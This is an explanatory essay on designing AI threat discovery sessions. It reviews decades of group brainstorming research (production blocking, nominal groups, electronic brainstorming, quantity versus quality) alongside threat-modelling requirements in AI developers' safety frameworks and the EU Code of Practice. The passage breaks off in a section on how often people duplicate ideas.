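# Group idea-generation research and the design of AI threat discovery sessions

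## What is a threat discovery session, and what would a good one produce?

A threat discovery session is an organised effort by several people to list ways an AI system could lead to serious harm, including ways nobody has yet written down. Each entry is a harm route, meaning a sequence of steps by which an AI system could bring about the harm through misuse or malfunction. A session can be a workshop, an expert panel or a few rounds of written questions.

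There is little direct evidence on which form works best. The indirect evidence comes from about seventy years of experiments by psychologists and management researchers on how groups generate ideas, mostly with students, harmless topics and short sessions. Probably only some of those results hold for specialists listing threats.

### From threat model to test

A threat model is an account of who or what could cause harm, and by what steps. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, defines threat models more briefly as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". Developers need a threat model because they cannot test a system for danger in general. A language model will respond to almost any request, so someone first has to decide which responses would matter.

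The steps from threat model to test are easiest to follow in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google starts with the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum set of capabilities a model would need for them. It calls this set a "critical capability level". Google then runs "early warning evaluations", which test the scenarios from the threat modelling and show how close a model is to the level. If a model reaches no level, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because the model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to a severe scenario.

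If the threat modellers overlooked a route, nobody would derive a capability level from it or write an evaluation for it. The model would pass, and its test results would look the same as a safe model's.

In practice the gap is a little smaller. A test written for one route can catch a capability that another route also needs, since planning and tool use serve many purposes. Google also says it keeps looking for risk domains beyond its present four (weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research together with misalignment), and it monitors models after release. But tests overlap only by luck, and by the time monitoring finds a route, somebody may already be using it.

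Anthropic treats the completeness of its list of threats as something it has to argue for. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight numbered claims in assessing misalignment in high-stakes settings (roughly, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions where much depends on it), and the seventh is "Threat modeling is sufficient".

### What the rules require

This work now has some legal weight in the EU. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, and on 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Providers can use the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply, though following it is not conclusive proof.

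Signatories whose models carry "systemic risk" commit to a structured search, which starts with a list of possible risks. They draw up the list from the types in the Code's appendix, taking into account incidents, near misses and what they know of similar models. They then analyse the entries, decide which are systemic, and add the risks that the Code specifies for everyone. For each risk they write scenarios, in whatever number and detail is "appropriate". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the procedure as a cycle of identifying, analysing and mitigating that providers repeat until all identified risks are acceptable, so a risk that nobody identified never enters the cycle.

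Anthropic's policy has a similar feature. Each Risk Report must give the criteria for choosing threat models, the threat models themselves and the evidence about what each AI model can do. In some cases, the policy also provides for outside reviewers, whose tasks include judging whether the report has enough information to assess "the identified risks". A reviewer could still object that the list of risks is too short, but the task as written does not include checking for missing ones.

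There is little guidance on how to search for threats. The AI Office's Code lists "expert interviews and/or panels" as one of eight example methods for gathering information about a risk, alongside literature reviews and incident databases. That passage doesn't specify whom to invite, whether they should talk or write, or when they should stop. The Code does require open-ended testing of the model to find unexpected behaviour. Such testing is less suited to finding surprises in the setting where the model is used, such as a weak point in the daily work of a public office. A developer needs people who know the setting to find those.

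### Brainstorming and the standard experiment

The best-known method for getting ideas out of a group is brainstorming. Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, began to develop it in 1939 because his employees, working alone, produced few good ideas for campaigns, and he made it popular with the book *Applied Imagination* in 1953. He gave groups four rules:

- go for quantity;
- hold back criticism until later;
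- welcome wild ideas;
- combine and improve on the ideas of others.

The first rule is based on the assumption that a longer list is more likely to contain an excellent idea. The second is meant to keep people from censoring themselves. Osborn intended the method for groups of about 12, with experts and novices together, and recommended it for simple problems with a single target. He also claimed that people would produce more ideas in such a group than alone, and researchers set out to test this claim.

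Four people in a meeting will nearly always list more ideas than one person working alone, so comparing the two doesn't show whether meeting helps. Researchers therefore compare an interactive group, whose members hear or read one another's ideas as they go, with a nominal group of the same number of people working alone. They pool the nominal group's ideas and remove duplicates. If four people working alone list 20 ideas each, and 55 of the 80 are distinct, an interactive group of four must list more than 55 distinct ideas for the meeting to have increased the count.

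In a typical experiment, the researcher recruits university students and randomly assigns them to one kind of group or the other. Everyone gets Osborn's rules and about 15 minutes to come up with ideas on an everyday or fanciful topic, such as how to improve the university or what would happen if people had an extra thumb on each hand. The students need no special knowledge, nobody acts on the ideas, and most groups never meet again.

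Next, researchers score the ideas. Quantity is the number of distinct ideas, so coders must first decide when two differently worded ideas are the same. To measure originality, judges rate how uncommon an idea is, or researchers count how often it appears across all participants. To measure feasibility, judges rate how well an idea could work in practice. Many researchers then count an idea as "good" if it passes a cut-off on both scales. Usually at least two people rate a sample of the ideas independently, to check that the scores don't just reflect one person's taste.

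The emphasis among these measures has shifted over three phases of research, according to the review chapter *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014). In the first, researchers compared the quantity of ideas from interactive and nominal groups, found that interactive groups did much worse, and identified production blocking (the loss of ideas from having to wait one's turn to speak) as the major cause. In the second, they studied how waiting affects a person's thinking and whether other people's ideas can also stimulate it. Only in the third did they study quality and whether people can pick out their own best ideas. The oldest and largest part of the evidence therefore concerns the number of ideas, which is not the main purpose of a threat discovery session.

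### Twelve specialists and an election office

The comparison uses a single example, in which twelve specialists meet to list, in broad terms, how someone could use AI to disrupt an election office. They include a former county clerk, a voter records manager, two security engineers, a disinformation researcher, an election lawyer, a ballot printer and several people who build or test language models.

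Almost any group would list false notices about polling places, a cloned voice that impersonates an official, and an intrusion into the office's computers. Other entries depend on who attends. A security engineer might not think of flooding the office with machine-written paperwork, but the former clerk may know of a week when the office has no spare capacity, and may see that a flood that week would do more damage than any intrusion.

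Existing frameworks partly cover these threats. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists election interference under harmful manipulation, which the company defines as the strategic distortion of human behaviour. The clerk's flood of paperwork fits that definition badly because it persuades nobody, and it is hardly a sophisticated cyber attack either. A route to harm can therefore be missed because it falls between two categories that each look complete.

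OpenAI also considers many manipulation risks better handled by monitoring after release than by evaluations before it. For some entries, the useful product of the session would therefore be a pattern for the monitoring team to watch for rather than a new test, though someone would still need to identify the route first.

### The best idea and the whole list

The twelve specialists need to miss as few threats as possible, because an attacker needs only one route that the defenders overlooked. An excellent entry on their list doesn't make up for a missing one. By contrast, an advertising team that brainstorms slogans will use only one, so its session succeeds if it finds one excellent slogan, even if it misses forty good ones.

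The right measure for a threat discovery session is coverage, the share of all relevant routes to harm that its list contains. If 40 relevant routes exist and the list contains 26, coverage is 65 per cent. Adding duplicates or unworkable routes doesn't change coverage, but it takes up more of the reviewers' time.

Coverage and quantity can diverge because a drop in each specialist's output removes few of the common routes from the list but many of the rare ones. If all twelve specialists know a route and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance that it reaches the list is 1 − (1 − 0.5)^12, or more than 99.9 per cent. If the format of the meeting halves each person's chance to 25 per cent, that route still reaches the list about 97 per cent of the time. But the chance of listing a route that only the former clerk knows falls from 50 per cent to 25.

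The numbers are invented, and in a real conversation the chances would not be independent, since one person's remark may prompt or silence another. But the asymmetry does not depend on the exact figures. If only one participant could know a route, whether the session finds it depends almost entirely on whether that person attends, thinks of it, and is willing to say it.

Coverage is harder to measure than quantity. An experimenter can count the ideas on a list, but nobody knows how many relevant routes exist. That number also depends on how finely people divide the routes, since "impersonating an official" could be one route or fifteen, and on what counts as serious. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and much of what could go wrong at one election office would fall short of both figures.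 Whoever convenes the twelve should settle the level of detail and the threshold of harm beforehand, or two sessions on the same topic will not be comparable.

A good session would produce a list of distinct routes, described at roughly the same level of detail. Each would be plausible enough to deserve a check and specific enough for someone to derive a test or a monitoring rule from it. The list should include routes that the existing threat model lacks. This requirement is stricter than the originality scores used in experiments, because an idea that is rare among students can still be familiar to the people who wrote the threat model.

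### When a laboratory finding should carry over

The standard experiment and the election session differ in at least five respects.

| | Standard experiment | Election office session |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Students with much the same relevant knowledge | Specialists who each know things the others do not |
| Topic | Everyday or fanciful | Technical, and spread over several fields |
| Stakes | None after the session ends | Reputation, confidentiality, possible misuse of the list |
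| Time | About 15 minutes | Hours, or several meetings |
| Measure | Number of ideas, rated originality and feasibility | Coverage, especially of rare routes |

The experiments can still apply to threat discovery sessions despite the differences in the table, because a difference matters only if it changes the mechanism that produces the effect. Students and election lawyers both have to take turns speaking, so a loss caused by waiting for a turn should appear in both settings. But a loss caused by boredom with a question about extra thumbs might vanish among people who care about the outcome. The question for each finding is therefore whether the effect depends on who takes part, the topic, the stakes, the time allowed, or what the researchers measured.

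The answers can point in opposite directions for a single finding. Students in a group are close to interchangeable, so when one stays quiet another will often supply the same idea, but nobody else will supply the former clerk's. An experiment with students could therefore overstate how much motivation suffers in a group of specialists while understating how much is lost each time a specialist stays quiet. The difference in session length is also hard to interpret. Fifteen minutes may be too short for students to get past the obvious ideas, in which case an effect found there applies only to the start of a longer session.

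The question about measurement is perhaps the easiest to overlook. When a researcher reports that one format yielded more ideas than another, the extra ideas may be ones that any competent group would have reached, or they may include some that only one person could supply. The twelve specialists mostly need to know which is the case, and they can't tell from the total number of ideas.

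## Do people working apart produce more ideas than a group that talks?

People working apart produce more ideas than a group that talks, usually by a wide margin. Osborn expected the opposite, writing in the 1957 edition of *Applied Imagination* that "the average person can think up twice as many ideas" in a group as alone. The psychologists Taylor, Berry and Block published the first test of that claim a year later.

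### How the first test worked

Taylor, Berry and Block had 48 men brainstorm in 12 groups of four, and another 48 men brainstorm alone. Everyone followed Osborn's four rules and worked on the same three problems in the same order. Afterwards the researchers used a table of random numbers to sort the men who had worked alone into 12 nominal groups of four, and scored each nominal group as if its members had worked together.

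The researchers counted each idea only once, so if one appeared on three of the four lists, they struck out two copies. This lowered the count almost entirely for the people who worked apart, since people in a group hear what has already come up and mostly avoid repeating it. Even so, the nominal groups had nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that talked.

For a threat discovery session, it seems right to give groups and people working alone equal time, because the scarce resource is the specialists' hours, and an hour-long meeting of twelve people uses twelve of them. Equal time may be unfair to the talking groups, since four people must share a session that a person working alone has in full. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, considered giving four-person groups four times as long, but doubted that this would be fairer, because group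 members can go on thinking while somebody else talks.

### Twenty-two experiments and a meta-analysis

Diehl and Stroebe listed 22 experiments that compared nominal groups, whose members work apart, with groups that talk. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, including all 17 that used groups of three or more. The other five experiments used pairs, and four of those were ties.

The loss from talking also seems to grow with size in groups larger than three. Bouchard and Hare compared groups of five, seven and nine in 1970, and the gap between talking and nominal groups widened as the groups grew. Rietzschel's 2005 doctoral thesis, *From Quantity to Quality*, also describes a loss that increases with group size. This suggests that twelve specialists talking around one table would produce fewer ideas than the same twelve working apart, although none of the 22 experiments used groups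 that large.

People who weren't students also produced more ideas alone than in groups. Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad (1963), in *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples*, gave problems to 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company, now 3M. Each person worked on some problems alone and comparable ones in a group of four, so the result didn't depend on who was assigned to work alone or in a group. The blog post *What's the optimal size of a creative brainstorming group?* quotes a count from the popular book *Quiet* that the members of 23 of the 24 groups had more ideas when they worked on their own.

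A 1991 meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas confirmed that groups that talk produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working apart. Byron asks why brainstorming remains so popular and quotes their conclusion that its popularity is "unequivocally and substantively misguided".

Mullen and colleagues also found that the loss was larger in bigger groups, when an experimenter was present, when people spoke into a tape recorder instead of writing, and when members of the nominal group worked alone rather than side by side. They thought this pattern fitted social explanations, such as nervousness in front of other people, well, but fitted procedural ones, such as waiting for a turn, only marginally. Stroebe and Diehl criticised the analysis, and a later article offered an alternative one.

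Session designers need to know the cause, because nerves and waiting call for different remedies. Comparisons between experiments are fairly weak evidence about causes, because experiments with larger groups or different recording methods tend to differ in other ways too. Some of the features also fit both explanations, since a larger group means both a larger audience and a longer wait. An experiment that adds waiting and changes as little else as possible would give better evidence, and Diehl and Stroebe had already done roughly that.

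### Do people in groups just try less?

Diehl and Stroebe tested three possible causes of the gap between groups and individuals: free riding, evaluation apprehension and production blocking. Two of their four experiments dealt with evaluation apprehension, in which people hold back ideas for fear of what others will think. This fear reduced output but didn't seem to explain much of the gap.

Free riding means making less effort because others will contribute, or because nobody can see one's own share. To test whether it made groups less productive, Diehl and Stroebe paid 48 boys aged 15 to 17 from a school in Tübingen to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign guest workers. Half worked in groups of four and half alone, for 15 minutes. The experimenters told some boys in each half that each person's output would be assessed, and the others that only the pooled output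 of four would be. If boys in groups slacked off because nobody could see their share, personal assessment should have closed most of the gap between them and the boys working alone.

| | Talking groups | Nominal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Personal assessment | 32.33 ideas | 84.33 ideas |
| Collective assessment | 23.66 ideas | 64.66 ideas |

Personal assessment increased the number of ideas by roughly a third in both arrangements, but the talking groups with it had only half as many ideas as the nominal groups without it. Whether the boys talked or worked apart accounted for 83 per cent of the variance in the number of ideas, and the assessment instructions for about 8 per cent. Each average comes from three groups, so the exact figures are rough, but the gap between talking and working apart is too large and consistent to be plausibly due to chance.

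Free riding can still matter. Diehl and Stroebe point out that their task made contributing easy, because the boys had to stay for the full session anyway and suggesting an idea took little effort. Working out a plausible harm route takes more effort, and a busy election lawyer may well decide that the security engineers are already handling it.

People also seem to work harder when they think nobody else can do their part. In a 1982 experiment by Harkins and Petty, people wrote uses for an object on cards and dropped them into a common container, so nobody could tell who had written what. Participants who believed each group member had a different object produced more ideas than those who believed everyone had the same one. Whoever convenes the specialists could give each of them a part of the election office's work to cover and tell them that nobody else has it.

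### The experiment with the lights

Production blocking is the loss of ideas caused by waiting for a turn to speak. Waiting is hard to remove from a conversation, so Diehl and Stroebe instead made people working alone wait for turns.

Sixty psychology students were asked how Germany could reduce unemployment. They were divided into 15 groups of four, with three groups in each of five conditions. In three of the conditions, each student sat in a separate room with a microphone and a panel of four lights, one for each member of the group. When a student spoke, a sensor switched on that student's light on every panel, then switched it off after 1.5 seconds of silence.

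Some students could speak only when none of the lights was on. Of these, some heard the other three through earphones, while others heard nothing and could see only that somebody was talking. Another set of students had the same lights but could talk whenever they liked. In the remaining two conditions, students worked as an ordinary group in one room or worked alone. Everyone practiced for eight minutes on another topic, then spent 15 minutes on unemployment.

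| Condition | Had to wait for a turn | Heard the others | Mean ideas per group of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group in one room | Yes | Yes | 55.67 |
| Separate rooms, lights obeyed, earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.67 |
| Separate rooms, lights obeyed, no earphones | Yes | No | 45.67 |
| Separate rooms, lights ignored | No | No | 102.67 |
| Ordinary solitary work | No | No | 106.00 |

The most informative comparison is between the two conditions with lights and no earphones. In both, the students sat alone, heard nobody and saw the same lights. Those who could ignore the lights produced 102.67 ideas per group, and those who had to obey them produced 45.67. The rule about waiting was almost the only difference, but the experimenters also described the condition with waiting as a simulated group discussion and the other as individual work, which could have had some effect.

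The contrast between waiting and not waiting accounted for 96 per cent of the variance between conditions. Because all the students expected to be assessed individually, the experiment can't rule out that free riding adds to the loss of ideas in ordinary meetings.

With three groups per condition, the experiment is much better at detecting a large effect than at ruling out a moderate one. The three conditions with waiting ranged from 37.67 to 55.67 ideas, and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect of ten ideas in either direction from hearing other people.

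A larger experiment supports the main result. *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking on the Performance of Brainstorming* (1992), a thesis, tested 57 groups of three psychology students. Groups with little production blocking had significantly more ideas than groups with a lot of it. Outside evaluation had no significant adverse effect, which also counts somewhat against the social explanation that Mullen and colleagues preferred.

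### Why waiting costs ideas

A shortage of speaking time doesn't explain the groups' lower output well. In the ordinary groups of the lights experiment, people talked for only 73 per cent of the session, and the schoolboys' groups had voiced more than 90 per cent of their ideas after 10 to 12 of their 15 minutes. Distraction doesn't look like the main cause either, since students who couldn't hear anyone also lost more than half their ideas.

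Diehl and Stroebe suggested two other possibilities. Short-term memory holds only a few ideas, so someone keeping an unspoken idea in mind may be unable to develop a new one. Or waiting may affect motivation, because a person alone feels obliged to fill the whole session, while a group member can relax and let the others talk.

Nijstad and Stroebe developed the explanation based on memory into a model, which they set out in *How the group affects the mind* (2006). They treat idea generation as a repeated search through associative memory, in which one piece of knowledge calls up others connected to it. Each search has two stages:

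- activating some relevant knowledge;
- using that knowledge to produce ideas.

The former county clerk might start by thinking about the weeks before an election. That brings to mind the filing deadlines, the temporary staff and the pile of unopened post (activation). From these she gets the idea of the paperwork flood and perhaps a couple of related ideas (production). When she can't think of any more, she needs a new starting point. Nijstad and Stroebe call a search that produces no ideas a cognitive failure, and argue that such failures largely determine how long people keep trying.

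In the model, turn-taking interferes with both stages. If the clerk has to remember the paperwork idea for several minutes while she waits her turn, she may forget the train of thought that would have led to the next idea, and she may not reach a new starting point.

Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2003), in *Production blocking and idea generation*, had tested the effect of blocking more directly. In three experiments, people worked alone at computer terminals, so they had no audience or teammates to lean on. The experimenters simulated blocking by imposing delays between having an idea and entering it. Fairly long delays disrupted the organisation of ideas, roughly the tendency of related ideas to come in runs. Unpredictable delays reduced flexibility, meaning people moved less readily between kinds of idea.

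The two effects suggest that speaking in a fixed order, the usual fix for an unruly meeting, solves only part of the problem. In open discussion, a specialist's wait is both long and unpredictable. A fixed order makes the wait predictable, which may help people think of a wider range of ideas, but if twelve people each speak for a minute, the wait is still eleven minutes. Bouchard found in 1972 that groups produced more when members spoke in a fixed order and had to say "pass" if they had nothing to add, though Diehl and Stroebe attributed this to less free riding, since everyone could see who contributed.

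As part of the model, Nijstad and Stroebe also argue that other people's ideas help to activate relevant knowledge. A remark by the ballot printer about delivery dates could give the clerk a starting point that she would not have found alone. So a meeting probably both helps and hinders idea generation, but in an ordinary conversation it hinders much more than it helps. The natural format to try is one that lets people see one another's ideas without having to wait their turn.

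### Writing instead of talking

Two common formats of this kind are brainwriting, in which people write ideas on paper and pass the sheets around, and electronic brainstorming, in which they type at the same time and read each other's ideas on a screen. Rietzschel and Nijstad (2020) write in *Group Creativity*, an encyclopedia article reviewing the field, that the loss disappears with both methods. They add that there is evidence that people are stimulated to reach ideas they probably would not have had alone.

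Street found in 1974 that groups of three produced more ideas when each member wrote down their own than when one member recorded them for the group. Someone writing on a flip chart has much the same role as that recorder. Offner et al. (1996) tested flip charts in talking groups and found no benefit, possibly because people had to wait for their ideas to be written down. Periodic pauses had no important effect either. A facilitator did help, and groups with one did about as well as nominal groups, whose members work separately. That is a notable result for talking groups, but the organisers could have got about as many ideas without a facilitator by having people work apart.

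In a 1994 review, Stroebe and Diehl had made the same complaint about the remedies in general. They wrote that even the most successful ones had only brought group members up to the level they would have reached individually. They attributed the lasting faith in group discussion to an "illusion of group effectivity".

Later researchers have been more optimistic, but some of their optimism is based on models. *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective*, a 2002 paper by Brown and Paulus, relies partly on computer simulations of associative memory. In the simulations, groups can potentially reach ideas that individuals alone are less likely to have. Brown and Paulus recommend exchanging ideas in writing or by computer, using mixed groups, and alternating between solitary and group work. These recommendations are sensible, but a simulation can only show what would happen if memory worked as the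 model assumes.

Controlling how people exchange typed ideas may also help. *Structuring Electronic Brainstorming Tasks to Improve Group Creativity*, by Van Eeckhout, Michinov and Le Rudulier, compared free electronic brainstorming with a version in which people produced ideas serially. The serial version led people to elaborate more on others' ideas, regardless of how many ideas they had or how good these were. Elaboration matters more in a threat discovery session than for most brainstorming topics, because a vague entry such as "AI could overwhelm the office" becomes usable only when somebody fills in the steps.

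### Can a large group at keyboards do better than people working alone?

Researchers have long disputed this for groups about the size of the election session. Part of the confusion comes from what those groups are compared with.

*Electronic Brainstorming And Group Size* (Gallupe, Dennis and colleagues, 1992) reports two experiments, one with 120 undergraduates in groups of two, four and six, and one with 144 in groups of six and twelve. Every group brainstormed both aloud and at computers. The larger groups produced more unique ideas and more high-quality ideas at the computers than aloud, while the smaller groups showed fewer differences between the two methods. This is good evidence that a large group should type instead of talk, but the experiments didn't include people working alone, so they don't show whether a group does better than people working apart.

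In *Computer Brainstorms*, Dennis and Valacich (1993) reported the reverse of the usual result, with groups of twelve at computers outperforming nominal groups. In three experiments with Connolly, published in *Idea Generation in Computer-Based Groups* (1994), large groups using a computer system again outperformed nominal groups of the same size. A fourth experiment led them to conclude that removing production blocking explained a significant part of the advantage. In *Group, Sub-Group, and Nominal Group Idea Generation*, Dennis and Valacich described two more studies in which whole groups at computers had more and better ideas than the same people split into subgroups or working individually.

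Blocking explains well why typing is better than talking, but it can't by itself explain an electronic group's lead over a nominal one, because people who work alone don't wait for anybody either. Reading other people's ideas may stimulate new ones. Duplication could also contribute to the difference. Twelve people working alone will write down the obvious ideas many times over, and the scorer strikes out the copies, while people who can see a shared list move on to something else.

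These explanations have different implications for specialists. Twelve undergraduates thinking about an everyday topic will come up with many of the same ideas. A ballot printer and a disinformation researcher should have fewer ideas in common beyond the obvious ones, so a shared list would save them less effort. If the cause is stimulation, the effect might well be stronger among people who know different things.

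The dispute culminated in two 1999 research notes. In *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming*, Dennis and Valacich conceded that for small groups the benefits of electronic brainstorming over nominal groups "are indeed an illusion", but maintained that for large groups it had clear advantages over both talking and working alone. Pinsonneault, Barki and colleagues replied in *Research Note. The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity* that neither the theory nor the data were enough to establish an advantage over nominal groups, even for groups of nine or more. Gallupe co-signed the reply, though he had led the 1992 experiments with Dennis and Valacich among his co-authors.

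Dennis and Williams (2008), in *Group Size Effects in Electronic Brainstorming*, report a meta-analysis of 21 articles on group size. They list reasons a group might produce more ideas or fewer. One person's idea may trigger an idea in someone else that would otherwise never have occurred, but reading the screen can interrupt one's own thinking, and typing is slower than speaking. More members mean more potential triggers, which is a reason to expect the gains to increase relative to the losses as a group grows. This reasoning doesn't establish the size at which the gains exceed the losses for a new topic and a new kind of participant.

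The experiments that favour large electronic groups are fairly consistent, but they come largely from one circle of researchers. Twelve people typing into a shared list will probably do about as well as twelve people working alone, and possibly better. Both sides of the dispute can accept that typing is better than having all twelve talk.

### Does the loss carry over to specialists?

Production blocking very probably affects specialists too, because they also have to take turns. In an hour-long discussion among twelve people, each person can speak for five minutes on average and spends the other 55 listening or waiting. Specialists may lose more ideas this way than students did. A route to harm with several steps takes longer to explain than a suggestion about unemployment, so everyone else waits longer, and it is harder to remember while waiting.

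It's less clear that working apart is enough. In the standard tasks, each student could produce a complete idea alone, without facts that only another member had. Some harm routes combine facts that different people know. The clerk knows which week the office is stretched, and a person who builds language models knows how easily a system can generate plausible paperwork. If neither knows what the other knows, neither will write the route down, and pooling their lists afterwards won't produce it. The experiments in the 1987 tally could hardly have detected this kind of loss, because it had so little chance to occur in their tasks.

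Some evidence suggests that the effect of group size depends on whether members have the same information. *The effects of numerical and logical group size on computer-mediated idea generation* (1995) describes an experiment with groups of five to ten people who communicated by computer. In some groups every member received all the information about the task, and in others each member had some unique information. As groups grew, the average member contributed less when everyone had the same information but more when the information was spread out. The usual advice to keep groups small may therefore be wrong for a session of specialists, at least if they communicate in writing. However, giving students different facts only weakly imitates the expertise a specialist gains from, for example, twenty years in an election office. Jarrett (2011), in *The much maligned group brainstorm can aid the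 process of combining ideas*, also describes an experiment with 108 students in which groups had advantages over individuals at combining existing ideas.

The standard tasks also placed unusually few factual constraints on ideas. Almost any consequence of an extra thumb counts as an idea, whereas a harm route has to fit how an election office works. *Brainstorming and task performance in groups constrained by evidence* (McGlynn, McGurk and colleagues, 2004) is among the few studies of brainstorming under this kind of constraint. More generally, Rietzschel and Nijstad note that groups tend to outperform individuals on problems with a demonstrably correct answer, because only one member has to find it and show the others. Checking a harm route is sometimes like that. If a security engineer proposes an attack on a system that the office stopped using years ago, the voter records manager can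 rule it out by saying so.

All this suggests dividing the work much as Diehl and Stroebe recommended in 1987, with people developing ideas individually and then discussing and evaluating them as a group. Specialists would probably benefit from a step in between, in which they silently read one another's lists and write again. The model builder could then see the clerk's note about the busy week and add the missing half of the route before anyone has to wait for a turn to speak.

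## Does a longer list contain more of the rare and valuable ideas?

Groups produce a longer list when their members work apart, and a longer list usually contains more good ideas. Whether it also contains more of the rare ones depends on who supplied the extra ideas. A hundred more from people who have never worked in an election office won't include something only a county clerk would know.

### The correlation between quantity and quality

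Osborn assumed that quantity brings quality, and the evidence appears to support him. In 1959, Parnes and Meadow found a correlation of .69 between the number of ideas people had and the number that a rater judged both highly original and highly useful. Diehl and Stroebe found a correlation of .82 in their experiment with the Tübingen schoolboys. Rietzschel, who cites both figures in his thesis, also found .69 in his own study.

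Diehl and Stroebe rated the boys' ideas for originality and feasibility on five-point scales, with 1 as the best score. A good idea had to score 1 on one scale and no worse than 2 on the other. Under personal assessment, the talking groups averaged 3 good ideas and the nominal groups 13.33. But average originality and feasibility did not differ significantly between any conditions. Diehl and Stroebe decided that quality ratings added too little information to be worth the effort, and they only counted ideas in their other three experiments.

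Many researchers made the same choice. *Relationship Between Idea-Quantity and Idea-Quality* lists nine studies that did not address quality, including Dennis and Valacich's 1993 paper on computer brainstorming. It adds that other researchers thought they didn't need to measure quality, typically because an earlier study had reported that it correlated with quantity.

The correlation is weak support for that decision, because part of it is arithmetic. The good ideas are a subset of all the ideas, so a group with 80 ideas has more chances to have a good one than a group with 20, even if its ideas are no better on average. Suppose every idea has the same chance *p* of being good, and that groups average *M* ideas with a variance of *V*. The expected correlation *r* between total ideas and good ideas then follows from

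r² = pV / (pV + (1 − p)M)

In the schoolboys' experiment, about 12 per cent of the ideas were good, the groups averaged 51 ideas, and the published results imply a variance of roughly 650 in the number of ideas per group. With these numbers, the formula gives a correlation of about .79, so chance alone would produce nearly all of the .82.

Asking for more ideas can still produce more good ones. But the correlation gives no reason to think that the ideas on a longer list are better on average, or that they include good ones other groups would have missed.

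### When more ideas find a rare one

The simplest explanation for why quantity helps is a chance model, which Rietzschel compares to flipping a coin. In this model, each new idea has a fixed chance of being good, regardless of what came before, so the only way to get more good ideas is to have more ideas.

The same model applies to a single rare idea. If each idea has a 1 per cent chance of being the rare one, 100 independent ideas have a 63 per cent chance of including it (1 − 0.99^100). A second hundred ideas take as much work as the first but raise the chance only to 87 per cent.

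The model fails for a threat discovery session because it treats all ideas as draws from the same pool. Suppose only the former county clerk, out of the twelve specialists, could think of the paperwork flood, and each idea she writes has a 5 per cent chance of being that one. If she writes ten ideas, the session has a 40 per cent chance of finding it.

| Who writes | Chance of finding the route |
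|---|---|
| The clerk, ten ideas | 40% |
| The clerk, twenty ideas | 64% |
| The clerk and a second such specialist, ten ideas each | 64% |
| The clerk, ten ideas, plus any number of people without the knowledge | 40% |

A convenor who looked only at the total could easily miss this. If all twelve specialists write ten ideas each, the list has 120 ideas, and the average chance per idea is about 0.4 per cent. The chance model gives 39 per cent for the whole list, close to the true figure of 40 per cent. If the convenor doubles the list to 240 ideas by inviting twelve more people who know nothing about election offices, the model predicts 63 per cent, but the true figure is still 40 per cent.

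A second clerk is probably more useful in practice than ten more ideas from the first, although the two are equal in the table. The 5 per cent is a guess about people with that background, and the first clerk may have worked in an office where the busy week never caused trouble. Her own chance could then be close to zero, and ten more ideas from her would not help. People without the knowledge might also help by saying something that prompts a clerk, but the model does not include this effect.

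### Looking for the single best idea

The chance model works better for organisations that, like the advertising team with its slogans, need only a few excellent ideas. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, judge a group by its best ideas, whose quality depends on

- how many ideas the group has;
- how good they are on average;
- how widely their quality varies;
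- how well the group can tell which are best.

A longer list is more likely to contain a rare and valuable idea. This follows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. If *F(z)* is the chance that one idea scores no higher than *z*, the chance that none of *n* independent ideas scores higher is *F(z)^n*, which shrinks as *n* grows. A group with 12 ideas has a 72 per cent chance of having at least one in the top tenth of all possible ideas, and a group with 28 has a 95 per cent chance.

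Those are close to the numbers of ideas in their experiment. They asked 44 students from a product design course to invent products for a sports shop or a home-goods shop. Every student took part in two kinds of 30-minute session. In one, groups of four talked the whole time. In the other, which Girotra and colleagues call the hybrid, people worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20.

A panel of 41 business students rated the business value of the 443 product ideas, and 88 students from the target market rated how likely they would be to buy each product. Both groups used ten-point scales.

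| | Alone first, then together | Together throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28.45 | 11.82 |
| Average business value | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Business value of the five best ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Purchase intent for the five best ideas | 6.20 | 5.30 |

Starting alone more than doubled the number of ideas and improved the best five. Much of that improvement probably comes from having more ideas to choose from. Five ideas are over 40 per cent of a list of 12 but less than a fifth of a list of 28, so the top five of the longer list would score higher even if its ideas were no better on average. The small difference in average quality is also less certain than it looks, because Girotra and colleagues treated thousands of individual ratings as separate observations, although the ideas came from only 22 group sessions. Some of the advantage of starting alone disappeared when the groups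 had to choose their own best five.

Girotra and colleagues also tested the claim that people in a meeting improve each other's ideas. Judges sorted the ideas into categories, such as the type of product and its main benefit, and counted how many categories each idea shared with the one before it. Consecutive ideas were slightly more alike in the groups that talked throughout. Ideas that resembled the one before were no better than others on one of the two quality measures and worse on the other.

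That is good evidence against expecting a conversation to refine ideas into excellent ones. It is weaker evidence about combining knowledge, since the measure only captures whether neighbouring ideas fall into the same categories. A model builder who adds the missing half of the clerk's route is combining knowledge, unlike a student who follows one running shoe idea with another.

### How much do people repeat each other?

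Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, measured how often people who work apart duplicate each other's ideas. They collected 1,368 ideas from five courses on innovation and product development. In each course, 47 to 63 students independently contributed about five ideas each. The topics ranged from new business ventures to technology for university classrooms.

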